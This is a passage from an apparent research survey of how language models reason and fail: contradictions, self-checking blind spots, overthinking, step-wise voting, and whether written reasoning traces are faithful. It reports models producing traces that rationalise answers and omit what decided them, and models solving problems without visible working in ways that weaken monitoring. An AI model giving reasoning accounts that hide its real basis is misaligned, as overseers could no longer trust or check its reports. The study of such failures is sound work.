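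The two strongest models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, made fewer errors on questions with more than six cases to list or a count above 12 than on questions with smaller answers, so longer lists do not explain their errors. GLM-5.3's error rate was 2.3 times as high on the questions with larger answers as on those with smaller ones.

Building the benchmark also showed that agreement between models does not guarantee a correct answer. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 independently translated every puzzle into a formal version for the solvers, and an expert then reviewed the translations with an AI agent's help. Both translations needed correction on 27% of the questions where they had initially given the same answer.

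### Contradictory premises

In all the puzzles so far, the clues are compatible with each other. When they conflict, no arrangement satisfies them all, and a model that follows only some of them can still reach a confident answer. Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, tested whether models notice. A simplified version of one of their problems looks like this:

> If A then B. If B then C. If C then D. If D then E. If E then F. A is true. C is false. Is F true?

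A chain of premises leads from A to C, so C must be true, but another premise denies it. The model can answer "True", "False" or "Indeterminate", and only "Indeterminate" counts as correct. Islam and colleagues put the contradiction in the middle of the chain so that a model could not find it just by comparing the last premise with the question. They also replaced the letters with random made-up names and added irrelevant rules.

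The test covered sixteen open-weight models. Six of the seven instruction-tuned models, which answer directly, scored zero. The seventh, Mistral Small 3.2, was right once in 320 attempts. These models usually answered "True". All seven had followed chains of 128 steps without a mistake when the premises were compatible, so chain length did not cause the failures. The nine reasoning models scored between 7.5% and 72.5%.

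These scores don't prove that the instruction-tuned models were unable to recognise a contradiction. The prompt included no instruction to answer "Indeterminate" when premises conflict. In classical logic, contradictory premises imply every statement. If the premises make C both true and false, then "C or F" is true because C is true, and F must be true because C is false. The same argument proves that F is false. "Indeterminate" is therefore a sensible convention, but not the only defensible answer. The instruction-tuned models also had at most 128 output tokens, while most of the reasoning models had 6,144 or more. The higher limit was not enough by itself, since one version of Gemma 4 12B had it and scored only 7.5%.

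The position of the contradiction affected some of the reasoning models. The table shows how often they gave the expected answer when the contradicting premise came before or after the chain. Each figure is based on 20 problems.

| Model | Before the chain | After the chain |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 55% | 90% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 50% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 50% | 75% |
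| Qwen3.5-9B | 25% | 60% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 10% | 5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 75% | 70% |

The first four models did much better when the contradiction came after the chain, close to the question. For Gemma 4 12B and gpt-oss-20b, the difference was one problem. Two larger models, DeepSeek-R1 14B and a version of Phi-4-reasoning-plus, did better when the contradiction came first. So there is no general rule that models overlook early premises. Each position had only 20 problems, so moderate differences could be due to chance.

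None of these sixteen models is a frontier system, but stronger models also struggle to identify which premises conflict. Some questions in the harder part of *HyperLogic* ask for a set of rules that contradict each other but become compatible if any one is removed. The seven models could write and run code, yet they answered only 15% of these questions correctly on average, while they scored 57% on questions about people who always lie or always tell the truth. Finding such a set is harder than noticing a conflict because the model must also show that every rule in it is necessary for the contradiction.

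### The same question in other words

A model can also contradict itself across separate questions. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote 350 questions and four rewordings of each. Suppose the original is "If the oven is on, the kitchen is warm. The oven is on. Is the kitchen warm?" The main rewordings work as follows:

- **Double negation** uses the rule that "not not P" means P. The question becomes "Is it not the case that the kitchen is not warm?", and the answer is still yes.
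- **The contrapositive** replaces "if P then Q" with "if not Q then not P". The rule becomes "If the kitchen is not warm, the oven is not on", and the answer does not change.
- **A negation flip** asks "Is the kitchen not warm?", so the answer changes to no.
- **The passive voice** changes the grammar but not the logic, so it serves as a control.

Gu and Chen ran the tests in April 2026. They call a group of five questions consistent only if the model answers all five correctly.

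| Model | Original question right | All five versions right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, reasoning off | 98.9% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, reasoning on | 96.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning on | 92.9% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% |

This measure combines accuracy with consistency, since five wrong answers that agree count as inconsistent. But for GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning, nearly all the failures must be real contradictions. It failed on 39.7% of the groups but got only 1.1% of the original questions wrong, so in at least 38.6% of the groups it answered the original correctly and gave an incompatible answer to a rewording. If it had handled every version as well as the original, with independent errors, it would have got all five right in about 95% of the groups.

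The logical rewordings caused most of the errors. GPT-5.4-mini answered both the original and the reworded version correctly 98.7% of the time when the rewording was passive, 84.6% when it was a double negation, and 72.4% when it was the contrapositive. Unfamiliar wording alone cannot explain such a large gap.

GPT-5.4 scored 86.6% overall with or without reasoning, but reasoning caused large changes on different kinds of question, raising some scores and lowering others. Each row below covers 50 groups.

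| Kind of question | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Nested negation | 50% | 94% |
| Conditional fallacies | 84% | 98% |
| Propositional logic | 86% | 100% |
| Syllogisms | 94% | 94% |
| Several steps of inference | 100% | 100% |
| De Morgan's laws ("not both", "neither") | 100% | 100% |
| Quantifiers ("all", "some") | 92% | 20% |

A nested negation question contains several negations, such as "Is it not true that it is not the case that penguins are not birds?" If the statement being negated is true, the right answer is yes for an even number of negations and no for an odd number, so miscounting by one reverses the answer. Written steps let a model remove the negations one at a time, which may explain the gain from reasoning. However, with reasoning off, an instruction to think step by step left GPT-5.4's overall score unchanged.

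With reasoning on, the model became too cautious on the quantifier questions. It answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250, and Gu and Chen marked all 119 wrong. Every other answer was right. The 119 wrong answers were spread over 40 groups, so they could have completely filled at most 19. In at least 21 groups, then, the model gave a definite answer to one version of a question and answered "Cannot be determined" to another.

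Some quantifier inferences depend on a convention. For example, "all unicorns are white" implies "some unicorns are white" only if unicorns exist. If such questions caused the cautious answers, some of those answers may have been defensible. Switching between them and definite answers was still inconsistent. When the quantifier questions are excluded, reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score from 85.7% to 97.7%.

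### Steps that a model rejects when it sees them alone

A trace can also contradict a later answer. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, had models write proofs in a simple formal language and used a program to look for the first substantive error in each. The models often made an invalid inference in a proof but rejected the same inference when shown it alone.

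To measure such conflicts, Arkoudas and Batzoglou compare two sets of a model's judgements, such as the proofs it writes and its verdicts on single inferences. If m of the n judgements in one set are incompatible with some judgement in the other, their epistemic stability index is

ESI = 1 − ln(1 + γm/n) / ln(1 + γ),

where γ controls how heavily the index penalises small numbers of conflicts. With their usual setting of γ = 5, a model with no conflicts scores 1. The score falls to 0.77 if 10% of the judgements conflict and to 0.30 if half do. The two sets must be chosen independently, because a researcher who picked only inferences already known to cause trouble could produce almost any score.

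Arkoudas and Batzoglou report high instability even in leading models that did well on the separate tasks. They conservatively estimate that between 0.9% (GPT-5.2) and 4% (GPT-5) of proof lines contain a logical error. If errors were independent, a proof with a 4% error rate per line would have an even chance of containing a mistake by line 17. A model can therefore judge single inferences well and still write many faulty proofs.

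When a model rejects a faulty step, this is good evidence that it can recognise the error, but only if it also accepts valid steps. In one test of proof checking, however, DeepSeek-V3 rejected all 247 of the correct proofs. If a model can tell valid steps from invalid ones, the conflict between making an error and rejecting it suggests that the error arose from the demands of writing a long proof, not from ignorance of the rule. Sinha and colleagues found something similar with running totals. Models could look up numbers or add them when each task was separate, but made mistakes when they had to do both.

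## Why models miss their own errors, and what corrects them

A model often misses a faulty step when it checks its own work, even if it rejects the same step when it sees it alone, because the check starts from the same material as the mistake. For example, the trace that skipped the second fig in "pear, fig, plum, lime, fig, date, fig" ended with a total of 2. If the model checks this total by rereading its own lines, it finds two figs again, because the missing fig is not in them. It would have to return to the original list to find the error.

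Dai and Fan's counting traces contain many such checks, including recounts of a faulty copy and checks that only repeat a number the model had already named. In some traces, the model presents several methods as independent, but Dai and Fan point out that a single model generates them all, so their agreement doesn't test whether the number is right.

### How often self-checks catch an error

Li and colleagues found with ARBOR that Qwen3-8B's first check after an impossible derivation rarely rejected it. The full breakdown separates derivations the model accepted from those it never checked.

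| Task | Never checked | Checked and rejected | Checked and accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 59% | 5% | 36% |
| 24 Game | 44% | 24% | 32% |
| Planning problems | 40% | 31% | 29% |

Making the model check more of its steps would solve only part of the problem, because it often accepted impossible derivations that it had checked: 89% of the time in the logic puzzles, 57% in the 24 Game and 49% in the planning problems.

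When the model repeated a check and nothing relevant had happened since the first one, the verdict changed in fewer than 1% of cases in the logic puzzles and the 24 Game, and in 5% in the planning problems. Many of the results were correct, so most verdicts should have stayed the same. But when the model withdrew a wrong answer that it had committed to partway through, a failed check came before the change only 7% of the time.

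### The same error under another name

A model may be more critical of an error that seems to come from someone else. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by showing models the same mistake in two places. In one version the mistake was in the user's message, and in the other it was in the model's own unfinished reply. Some mistakes were trivial, such as an answer that was off by one, and others were wrong steps in longer solutions. If A(own) and A(user) are the shares of cases in which the model still reaches the right answer, then

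blind spot = 1 − A(own) / A(user).

A model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors but only 28% of its own has a blind spot of 65%, which is the relative drop between the two rates. The average for 14 open-weight models without reasoning training was 64.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4's was 41.4%.

Part of this gap may come from where the error appears in the conversation rather than who made it. A model has to reply to a user's message, but it can stop once its own reply contains an answer. In Tsui's example, the model's reply to "What is 1 + 1?" already says 3, and the model stops without correcting it. Tsui acknowledges that the study's design cannot separate the effect of the speaker from that of the position. Adding the word "Wait" after the error, which makes the model continue, reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models evidently could correct many of the errors but did not start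 to do so. Tsui attributes this to training data, because the typical example in ordinary instruction datasets contains no words such as "wait" or "hold on", while reasoning traces contain dozens.

The result is less encouraging for errors that models had actually made. When Tsui showed models their own uncorrected mistakes as if a user had made them, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They may not have known what was wrong in the rest, in which case attributing the error to someone else would not help.

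When models act as judges, they are also more likely to accept their own mistakes than those of other models. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested this in six models, using wrong answers to questions about medical images. Even after adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high when the judge had produced it. At these odds, a judge that accepts 30% of other models' wrong answers would accept 50% to 79% of its own. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports a similar bias in ten frontier models, strongest for work they had just produced. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) therefore proposes reviewing work in a fresh session, where it looks like someone else's. Tsui's figures for real mistakes suggest that this alone would catch only a small additional share of them.

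Reasoning models recover much better from errors that researchers insert than from their own. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) cut correct traces from nine open-weight reasoning models at five points, inserted disruptions such as a wrong step or an invented mathematical fact, and let each model continue eight times. In most conditions, the models still reached the right answer in at least five of the eight continuations for nearly all problems. Larger models recovered more often, and early disruptions did more harm. Recovery could more than triple the length of the trace.

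These results are compatible with the low detection rates in ARBOR because the errors were different. Another model wrote the inserted mistakes, which interrupted reasoning that was going well, on problems all nine models had already solved. When a model makes its own error, it has assigned that step a high probability, and it may do so again when it checks.

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that small models trained to judge their own solutions became better at detecting and correcting errors while they reasoned.

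### Abandoning a right answer

Further reasoning can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. In *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025) asked models questions about sentences with nested clauses, such as "The cat that the dog that the boy saw chased meowed", including how many entities each sentence mentions. For a sentence with four entities, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both found the correct number and then began to doubt it. One trace reads, "Perhaps the answer is 3, excluding the case. I'm not sure."

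Some of Claude's scores fit the pattern, though they are only an example and not a measured rate. On implausible sentences with one nested clause, reasoning lowered its accuracy from 95% to 82.5% on a group of questions, half of which asked for this count. With three or more nested clauses, reasoning raised its accuracy on the same kinds of question.

*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) found that five reasoning models wrote 41% to 52% of their reasoning tokens after first reaching the answer they would eventually give, which leaves plenty of opportunity for an answer to change. To measure how often a right answer is later replaced by a wrong one, *Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) cut finished traces off after every step and added a sentence that forced the model to answer. The paper defines harmful overthinking as a case where at least one forced answer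 is right but the final answer is wrong.

Qwen3 and InternS1 reached a correct answer and then changed it to a wrong one on 20% to 22% of the questions in GPQA, a multiple-choice science test. Both did so on 33.3% of the questions in the 2025 AIME. In a picture puzzle about bricks, another model gave the correct count of 6, then wrongly stated that two bricks were missing on the right and changed its answer to 5. A judge model attributed most such changes from right to wrong in picture questions to misread pictures or faulty logic, and few to arithmetic.

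These rates probably overstate how often a model abandons an answer it has worked out, because a trace with hundreds of steps gives the model hundreds of chances to guess. Five independent random guesses among four options would include at least one correct answer 76% of the time. Caldarella and colleagues object that the losses were more common in free-form questions, where lucky guesses are less likely, than in multiple-choice ones. This is good evidence that luck isn't the whole explanation, although the two groups of questions may also differ in difficulty. The AIME figure comes from at most 30 problems.

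Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, measured the loss more directly. Stopping improves accuracy only if the answer the model would give now is more likely to be right than the one it would give after continuing. Every 512 tokens, they forced a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to answer, and found 379 points where it had the right answer to a mathematics problem. They then let it continue four times from each point, and at 348 of them it kept the right answer every time. On average, continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, and a few problems accounted for most of the loss.

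Another test by Zhou and colleagues shows that forcing an answer can make a model seem to have given up the right answer when it would still reach it if allowed to continue. At 90 points where the model had the right answer, they inserted a sentence claiming that it had made an error and that the answer should be a different, wrong number. The model's answer was right only 32% of the time when they forced it immediately, but 94% of the time when they let the model continue, almost the same as without the false hint.

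ARBOR is a stricter test because the correct solution has to appear in the trace. Of Qwen3-8B's traces that ended in a wrong answer or ran out of tokens, 17.7% contained a complete correct solution. The share was highest in the 24 Game, at 31%. Models can therefore reach a correct solution and still fail to give it as their answer, but how often this happens depends heavily on the task and on what counts as reaching a solution.

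Stopping early does little to improve accuracy. In Caldarella and colleagues' tests on questions about pictures, stopping once the answer stayed the same for five steps halved the length of the traces but lowered accuracy from 66.5% to 64.3%. Zhou and colleagues tried 44 practical stopping rules on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and none improved accuracy while saving tokens. Even using the correct answers to choose the best checkpoint to stop at would have raised accuracy by only 1.8 points.

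### Calculators and code

An outside tool can correct an error without relying on the model to judge its own work. Abdollahi and colleagues used Python expressions to recompute the miscalculated values in failed code-execution traces. This fixed 58% of the failures overall, and between 55% and 63% for each of the four models.

However, the researchers did the hardest part themselves, finding the mistake by comparing the trace with the real execution and writing the expression by hand. A model working alone would have to notice that it needed the tool and decide what to compute. The experiment also had no comparison group that tried again without the corrected value, so some of the improvement may come from trying again.

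Abdollahi and colleagues suggest different tools for other errors. A program that analyses the code's structure could track loops and skipped statements, and running a built-in function would show what it returns. Strict checks on the output could catch an answer that differs from the result in the trace. When the whole program is available and safe to run, running it avoids all of these errors.

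### Getting the data to the tool

A program can count a million items, but only the items it receives. Dai and Fan tested whether models could call a tool with an exact copy of a row of identical items. The models did not have to count anything.

One model, with a counting capacity of 352 items, copied rows of up to 420 items without error. In longer rows it left out whole blocks, making the copies 50 to 200 items short. The other model, with a counting capacity of 89, copied rows of up to 448 items without error but duplicated parts of longer ones. A tool that counted the copies would therefore have extended the second model's range about fivefold. For rows too long to copy correctly, the tool would have returned an exact count of a faulty copy, with no sign of a problem.

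The remedy is to pass a reference to the data. For example, if the surrounding software has stored the row in a file, the model can write a program that opens the file and counts the items. Because the model never has to reproduce the row, it can't miscopy it, although it can still name the wrong file or write the wrong program.

### Giving each item an anchor

Software can also change the list before the model reads it, for example by numbering the items, as in "1 a, 2 a, 3 a". The last number is then the count, and the model can refer to item 47 in its trace and find it again. Labels such as names or dates also help a model find its place, but it still has to count them. Hasani and colleagues' experiments showed that dividing a row into marked groups works in a similar way.

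There is strong evidence that distinct labels help models look things up. Three models that Dai and Fan tested made no mistakes with tables of up to 1,000 words, each paired with a number, far more items than any of them could count. None of the prompts that Dai and Fan tried raised counting capacity above what the plain question achieved, so instructions are a poor substitute for changing the data.

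Labels work best when a program adds them, because a model that numbers a long row itself may miscopy it. Even with labels, a model may still pick the wrong item, as Qwen2.5-7B did when it gave wrong names in the coin-flip task.

### Voting among independent attempts

Random slips differ from one attempt to the next, so a vote can remove them. If each of three independent attempts is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

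p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

If a model answers a question three times independently, and each attempt has probability p of being right, the majority answer is right about 90% of the time for p = 0.8. For p = 0.4, it is right only 35% of the time if the wrong attempts all give the same answer. With more attempts, the right answer can win with less than half the votes if the wrong answers are scattered.

Counting errors often coincide, so a majority vote may not remove them. A vote among the eight resold products, which were all the same model, would have confirmed their shared mistakes. Using different models may help, but they can also make the same errors, as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 sometimes did when they translated the *HyperLogic* puzzles.

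Answers taken from a single trace are even less independent. Zhou and colleagues forced models to answer at successive checkpoints in a trace, then took a vote among those answers. Compared with letting the trace finish, voting lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 77.3% to 71.8% and used more tokens. It lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 77.5% to 65.0%.

### Voting on every step

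Voting on final answers does not help much with very long tasks, because almost every attempt contains an error somewhere. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) therefore applies the vote to each step. The task is the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The method has three parts:

- A separate call to the model handles each move, so no call has to carry out a long procedure.
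- For each move, the system keeps asking for answers until one of them is k votes ahead of the others.
- It discards replies that show signs of being unreliable before they can count as votes.

The system completed the puzzle without an error. The mathematics of the vote explains how this is possible. Suppose that each reply is right with probability p, that replies are independent, and that all wrong replies agree with each other, which is the worst case. The right move then wins with probability

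1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ).

The table shows what this means for replies that are 99% accurate.

| Lead required (k) | Chance of choosing a wrong move | Chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically 0% |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | practically 0% |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

With a lead of four, the system needs only about four replies per move on average, but this calculation assumes the same accuracy at every position. If only 40% of replies are right at one position, and the wrong ones agree, the right move wins there 17% of the time. Requiring a larger lead lowers that chance further, and a single such position is enough to make the whole run fail.

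Dellibarda Varela and colleagues' test of Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that splitting the task is not enough without a reliable vote. *LEAD* describes a version in which each call receives only the current position and returns one move and the next position. This keeps earlier mistakes in the text from influencing later steps. But if one call returns a wrong position, the next has no history to check it against.

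Step-by-step voting also requires knowing in advance how to divide the task. In the Tower of Hanoi, each call needs only the current position of the disks, a known strategy determines the next move, and two replies can be compared by checking whether they give the same move. A proof or an open-ended search has no predetermined list of steps, and two valid next steps may look very different. A person or a model must first find a correct way to divide such a task, and voting on individual steps cannot reveal that the division is wrong.

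## Whether the trace shows how the answer was reached

A mistake in a trace may not have caused the wrong answer, though people who diagnose failures from traces usually assume it did. For example, a model might miscount the figs in a list at step 2 and end with the wrong number. The miscount may have led to that number, but the model may instead have reached it in some other way and written step 2 to fit.

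Three claims about a trace are easy to confuse:

- **The trace is valid.** Every step is true and follows from the problem or from earlier steps.
- **The answer depends on the trace.** If the trace had been different, the answer could have been different too.
- **The trace is faithful.** It reflects the computation that produced the answer.

A trace can satisfy one of these without the others. In an example from Panda and colleagues' study of arithmetic procedures, Mistral-7B answered 12, wrote out every step correctly and got 8, then answered 12 again. The steps are valid, but the first 12 cannot depend on them because it came before them. A model could also work out an answer in a single forward pass and then describe that computation accurately. The trace would be faithful even though the answer did not depend on it.

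Comparing a trace with the correct values, or asking another model to judge its steps, tests only whether the trace is valid.

### Answers that do not come from the written steps

In 434 of the 697 failed counting traces that Dai and Fan read, the answer cannot be derived from the visible reasoning. Some of these traces break off early and so give little evidence of where an answer came from. But even if the 434 include all 195 traces that failed to deliver an answer, the written work does not explain the answer in 239 of the other 502, or nearly half.

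Dai and Fan also read 80 traces that gave the right count for rows longer than the model's counting capacity, and 30 of them contain no actual count. One model with a capacity of 132 items stopped its tally of a 198-item row at 93, then wrote, "I'll settle on 198 as my count." Dai and Fan conclude that the model had the count available without counting the items. Some of the 30 may be lucky guesses, since the models gave many more wrong answers than right ones on rows beyond their capacity. Several models also wrote the same kind of text whether or not they could count the row, so the form of the trace did not show which answers to trust.

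In Panda and colleagues' study, right answers often followed a wrong step. For seven of the models, this happened in 12% to 20% of the examples, which amounts to 29% to 41% of their right answers. The models may have reached some of these answers without using the faulty step, but there are simpler explanations:

- **Rounding.** A step counted as wrong if it was off by more than 0.1%, which does not always change the final result. Magistral-Small gave a right answer despite a wrong step in 18% of examples, and many of its wrong steps were only roughly rounded.
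- **Later corrections.** The check used the first value that the model wrote for each step, even if the model corrected it afterwards. When Panda and colleagues used the last value instead, the share of steps that matched the reference before the first mismatch rose from 43% to 54% for Nemotron-3-Nano. It rose by no more than two points for the other six models.
- **Unused steps.** Some procedures compute a value that the final result does not need. In one example the last step is S7 = S2 + S5, so a mistake in S6 would do no harm.

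Panda and colleagues do not report how many cases each explanation covers, so the 12% to 20% figure does not measure unfaithful reasoning. The figure was about 2% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.5, but the results for those two models come from a smaller set of procedures.

Even when every written step was correct, the same seven models failed to give the right answer 11% to 27% of the time, so a reader checking those traces would find no faulty step.

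### The same answer to opposite questions

A trace can also look convincing but leave out what decided the answer. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, gave 15 models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?". The questions compared things like film release dates and the locations of places. In each pair, the correct answer is yes to one question and no to the other. The models reasoned step by step and answered each question ten times.

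To exclude random slips, Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. Its answers to that kind of comparison had to lean towards yes or no overall. And this lean had to favour the wrong answer on the question the model got wrong.

In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. In one of these traces, it reasoned that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Either argument might persuade a reader who saw only one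 trace. Neither mentions the order of the two names, although that was the only difference between the questions.

The table shows the share of the 4,834 pairs that met all three conditions.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
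| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning on | 0.04% |

Reasoning models did much better, but more reasoning did not always help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had slightly more unfaithful pairs with a limit of 64,000 tokens than with a limit of 1,024. On some questions that it had declined to answer under the lower limit, it made up reasons for a yes or a no under the higher one. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

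Arcuschin and colleagues believe that the models often lean towards an answer first and then find reasons for it. They also consider another explanation, that a change in wording leads a model to recall different facts, in which case the trace could be an accurate record of reasoning from bad information. Two findings suggest that this is not the full explanation. The models often altered a fact in a way that supported their usual answer, for example by giving the same film two different release dates. Linear probes could also partly predict the lean from the model's activations before the reasoning began. Arcuschin and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

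They say they measure "behavioural faithfulness", meaning that a model's traces and answers are consistent with each other across related questions. A model that fails this test cannot be following one stable rule, but passing does not show that the model computed its answers the way it wrote down.

### Swapped traces and rows of dots

Other experiments remove the meaning from the trace and check whether the answers get worse. In July 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* described several of them for a general audience. In the best known, Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University trained models to find paths through mazes.

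*Beyond Semantics* (2025) reports results for language models trained further on one of two sets of maze examples. In the first set, each example contained a maze, a record of a search through it and the correct path. The record listed the squares the search considered, with the distance travelled to reach each one and an estimate of the distance left. For the second set, the researchers shuffled the records, so each maze kept its own path but came with the search record of a different maze. A program then checked the traces that the trained models wrote. The table shows the results. Each test set contains mazes built by a different method.

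| Test set | Right path, correct traces in training | Right path, swapped traces in training | Valid traces after swapped training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| 2 | 99.9% | 98.2% | 0% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 76.6% | 0% |
| 4 | 53.4% | 38.1% | 0% |
| 5 | 6.0% | 0.7% | 0% |

On the first two sets, the model trained on swapped traces found nearly every path but wrote no valid traces. It did clearly worse on the others, where meaningful traces still helped. A position paper from the group, *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), reports that accuracy stayed high when the training traces were all correct or all swapped, but dipped when the two were mixed. The paper suggests that a consistent pattern in the training text may matter more than the text's meaning.

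These results show that a model can write something that looks like a search and get its answer by other means. They are weaker evidence about models in general use, because the swap took place in the training data. A model trained only on irrelevant traces has to learn to find the path without them, which a model trained on useful traces does not need to do.

Quanta also describes a 2024 study from New York University in which rows of dots worked about as well as a readable chain of thought. Each extra dot lets the model do more computation. But the dot is the same token whatever the model has worked out, so it cannot carry a result back to the first layer as a written total does. Dots can therefore help with work the model can do in parallel, but they cannot replace written values in a long chain of steps that depend on each other.

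In a third study, from 2025, researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, found that 30% to 60% of the steps in open reasoning models' traces had minimal effect on the answers to mathematics questions. Deleting half the steps barely lowered accuracy. But traces are very repetitive, and if a trace contains the same result twice, deleting one copy will change nothing, even if the model relies on that result.

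Kambhampati compares the trace to people mumbling to themselves to jog their memory, where the exact words hardly matter. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta that the company's model "is reasoning like a human would". Tasks that a model can do only by writing out steps are a good test of these views.

### When the model needs the written steps

Sinha and colleagues found that models could add up far more numbers in one reply with reasoning than without written steps, so the trace is unlikely to be only a by-product. Shan and colleagues give more direct evidence from an experiment in which Qwen3-8B counted records. When they erased the activations of the list the model had written, nearly all of its counts were wrong.

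Dai and Fan show that a trace can override the model's internal state. They gave Gemma 4 26B a short history in which objects changed places, then replaced its activations for the last swap with those from a different history, leaving the text unchanged. When the model had to answer immediately, its answers matched the other history on 28% to 59% of questions, compared with 13% to 39% after a dummy edit. When it could reason first, it went back over the history in its trace, which undid the effect of the edit in 38 of 39 cases. In this task, the answer came from rereading the text. A row of identical items contains no such record for the model to reread.

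An older way to measure how much an answer depends on the trace is to cut the trace short. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) stopped traces after each sentence and asked the model for its answer. If the answer no longer changes after the third sentence, the model had probably settled on it by then, and the rest of the reasoning is post hoc. The paper warns that post-hoc reasoning may still be faithful, and that reasoning before the decision may be unfaithful.

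In *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), models tended to give the same answer with and without a trace when they had a strong initial belief about the question, but unfaithful traces were more common when that belief was weak. An unchanged answer is therefore a poor sign that the trace is unfaithful. Forcing a model to answer early can also distort the result, as Zhou and colleagues' test with false hints showed.

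### Changing a step

A more informative experiment is to change one step and let the model continue. Suppose a trace says that a list of seven items contains 3 figs, and a researcher changes the 3 to a 5 before the model works out how many items are other fruit. The right answer is still 4.

| What the model does next | What this suggests |
|---|---|
| Answers 2 | The answer depends on the altered number |
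| Recounts, corrects the 5 to a 3 and answers 4 | The model noticed the change, and the answer may depend on the corrected step |
| Answers 4 without comment | The altered number had no effect, perhaps because the model got the 3 from elsewhere |

The last two outcomes look the same if a researcher checks only final answers. This makes it harder to interpret the experiments by von Recum and colleagues, in which reasoning models nearly always recovered from errors inserted into their traces. This recovery might suggest that the traces did not matter.

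The recovered traces suggest that the models did use their traces to reach the answer. After a disruption, they often wrote phrases of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check", and then repaired the reasoning. A model that ignored its trace would not need to do this extra work. The prompt still contained the original problem and any correct steps before the disruption, so the model had enough information to derive the result again.

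Early disruptions also do more harm than late ones, which is hard to explain if the trace doesn't affect the answer but fits a model that builds on what it has written. Late in a trace, several earlier steps may already contain the result, so altering one step matters less.

Von Recum and colleagues also had another model paraphrase the trace up to a given point without changing its content. They checked 100 of the paraphrases against the originals by hand. When the models continued from a paraphrase, they expressed less doubt, wrote shorter traces and gave fewer right answers. The answer therefore depended on the trace, but partly on its style. Someone checking the paraphrase for false steps would find nothing wrong with it, even though it made a wrong answer more likely.

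The models could already solve all of these problems. A model may be less able to recover on a problem at the edge of its ability, where it cannot easily derive the missing result again.

### Reasoning that outsiders cannot see

The full trace is often unavailable. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the raw traces of their reasoning models, according to Quanta. In May 2026, when OpenAI's model solved the unit distance problem, a famous question in geometry, the company released a summary of the model's chain of thought that two experts had rewritten with the help of another model.

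A summary can omit a mistake, correct it or introduce a new one. If a summary contains no count, the model may still have counted in the hidden trace. An off-by-one error in a summary may come from the summarizing rather than the model's reasoning. This uncertainty also affects some of Dai and Fan's results, because several providers gave them only a paraphrase of the trace.

Models are also solving harder problems without writing anything down. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* in December 2026. One of its tests measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve with no written working. The Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models managed only problems of up to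 about 6 minutes. In the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that some of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than they expected.

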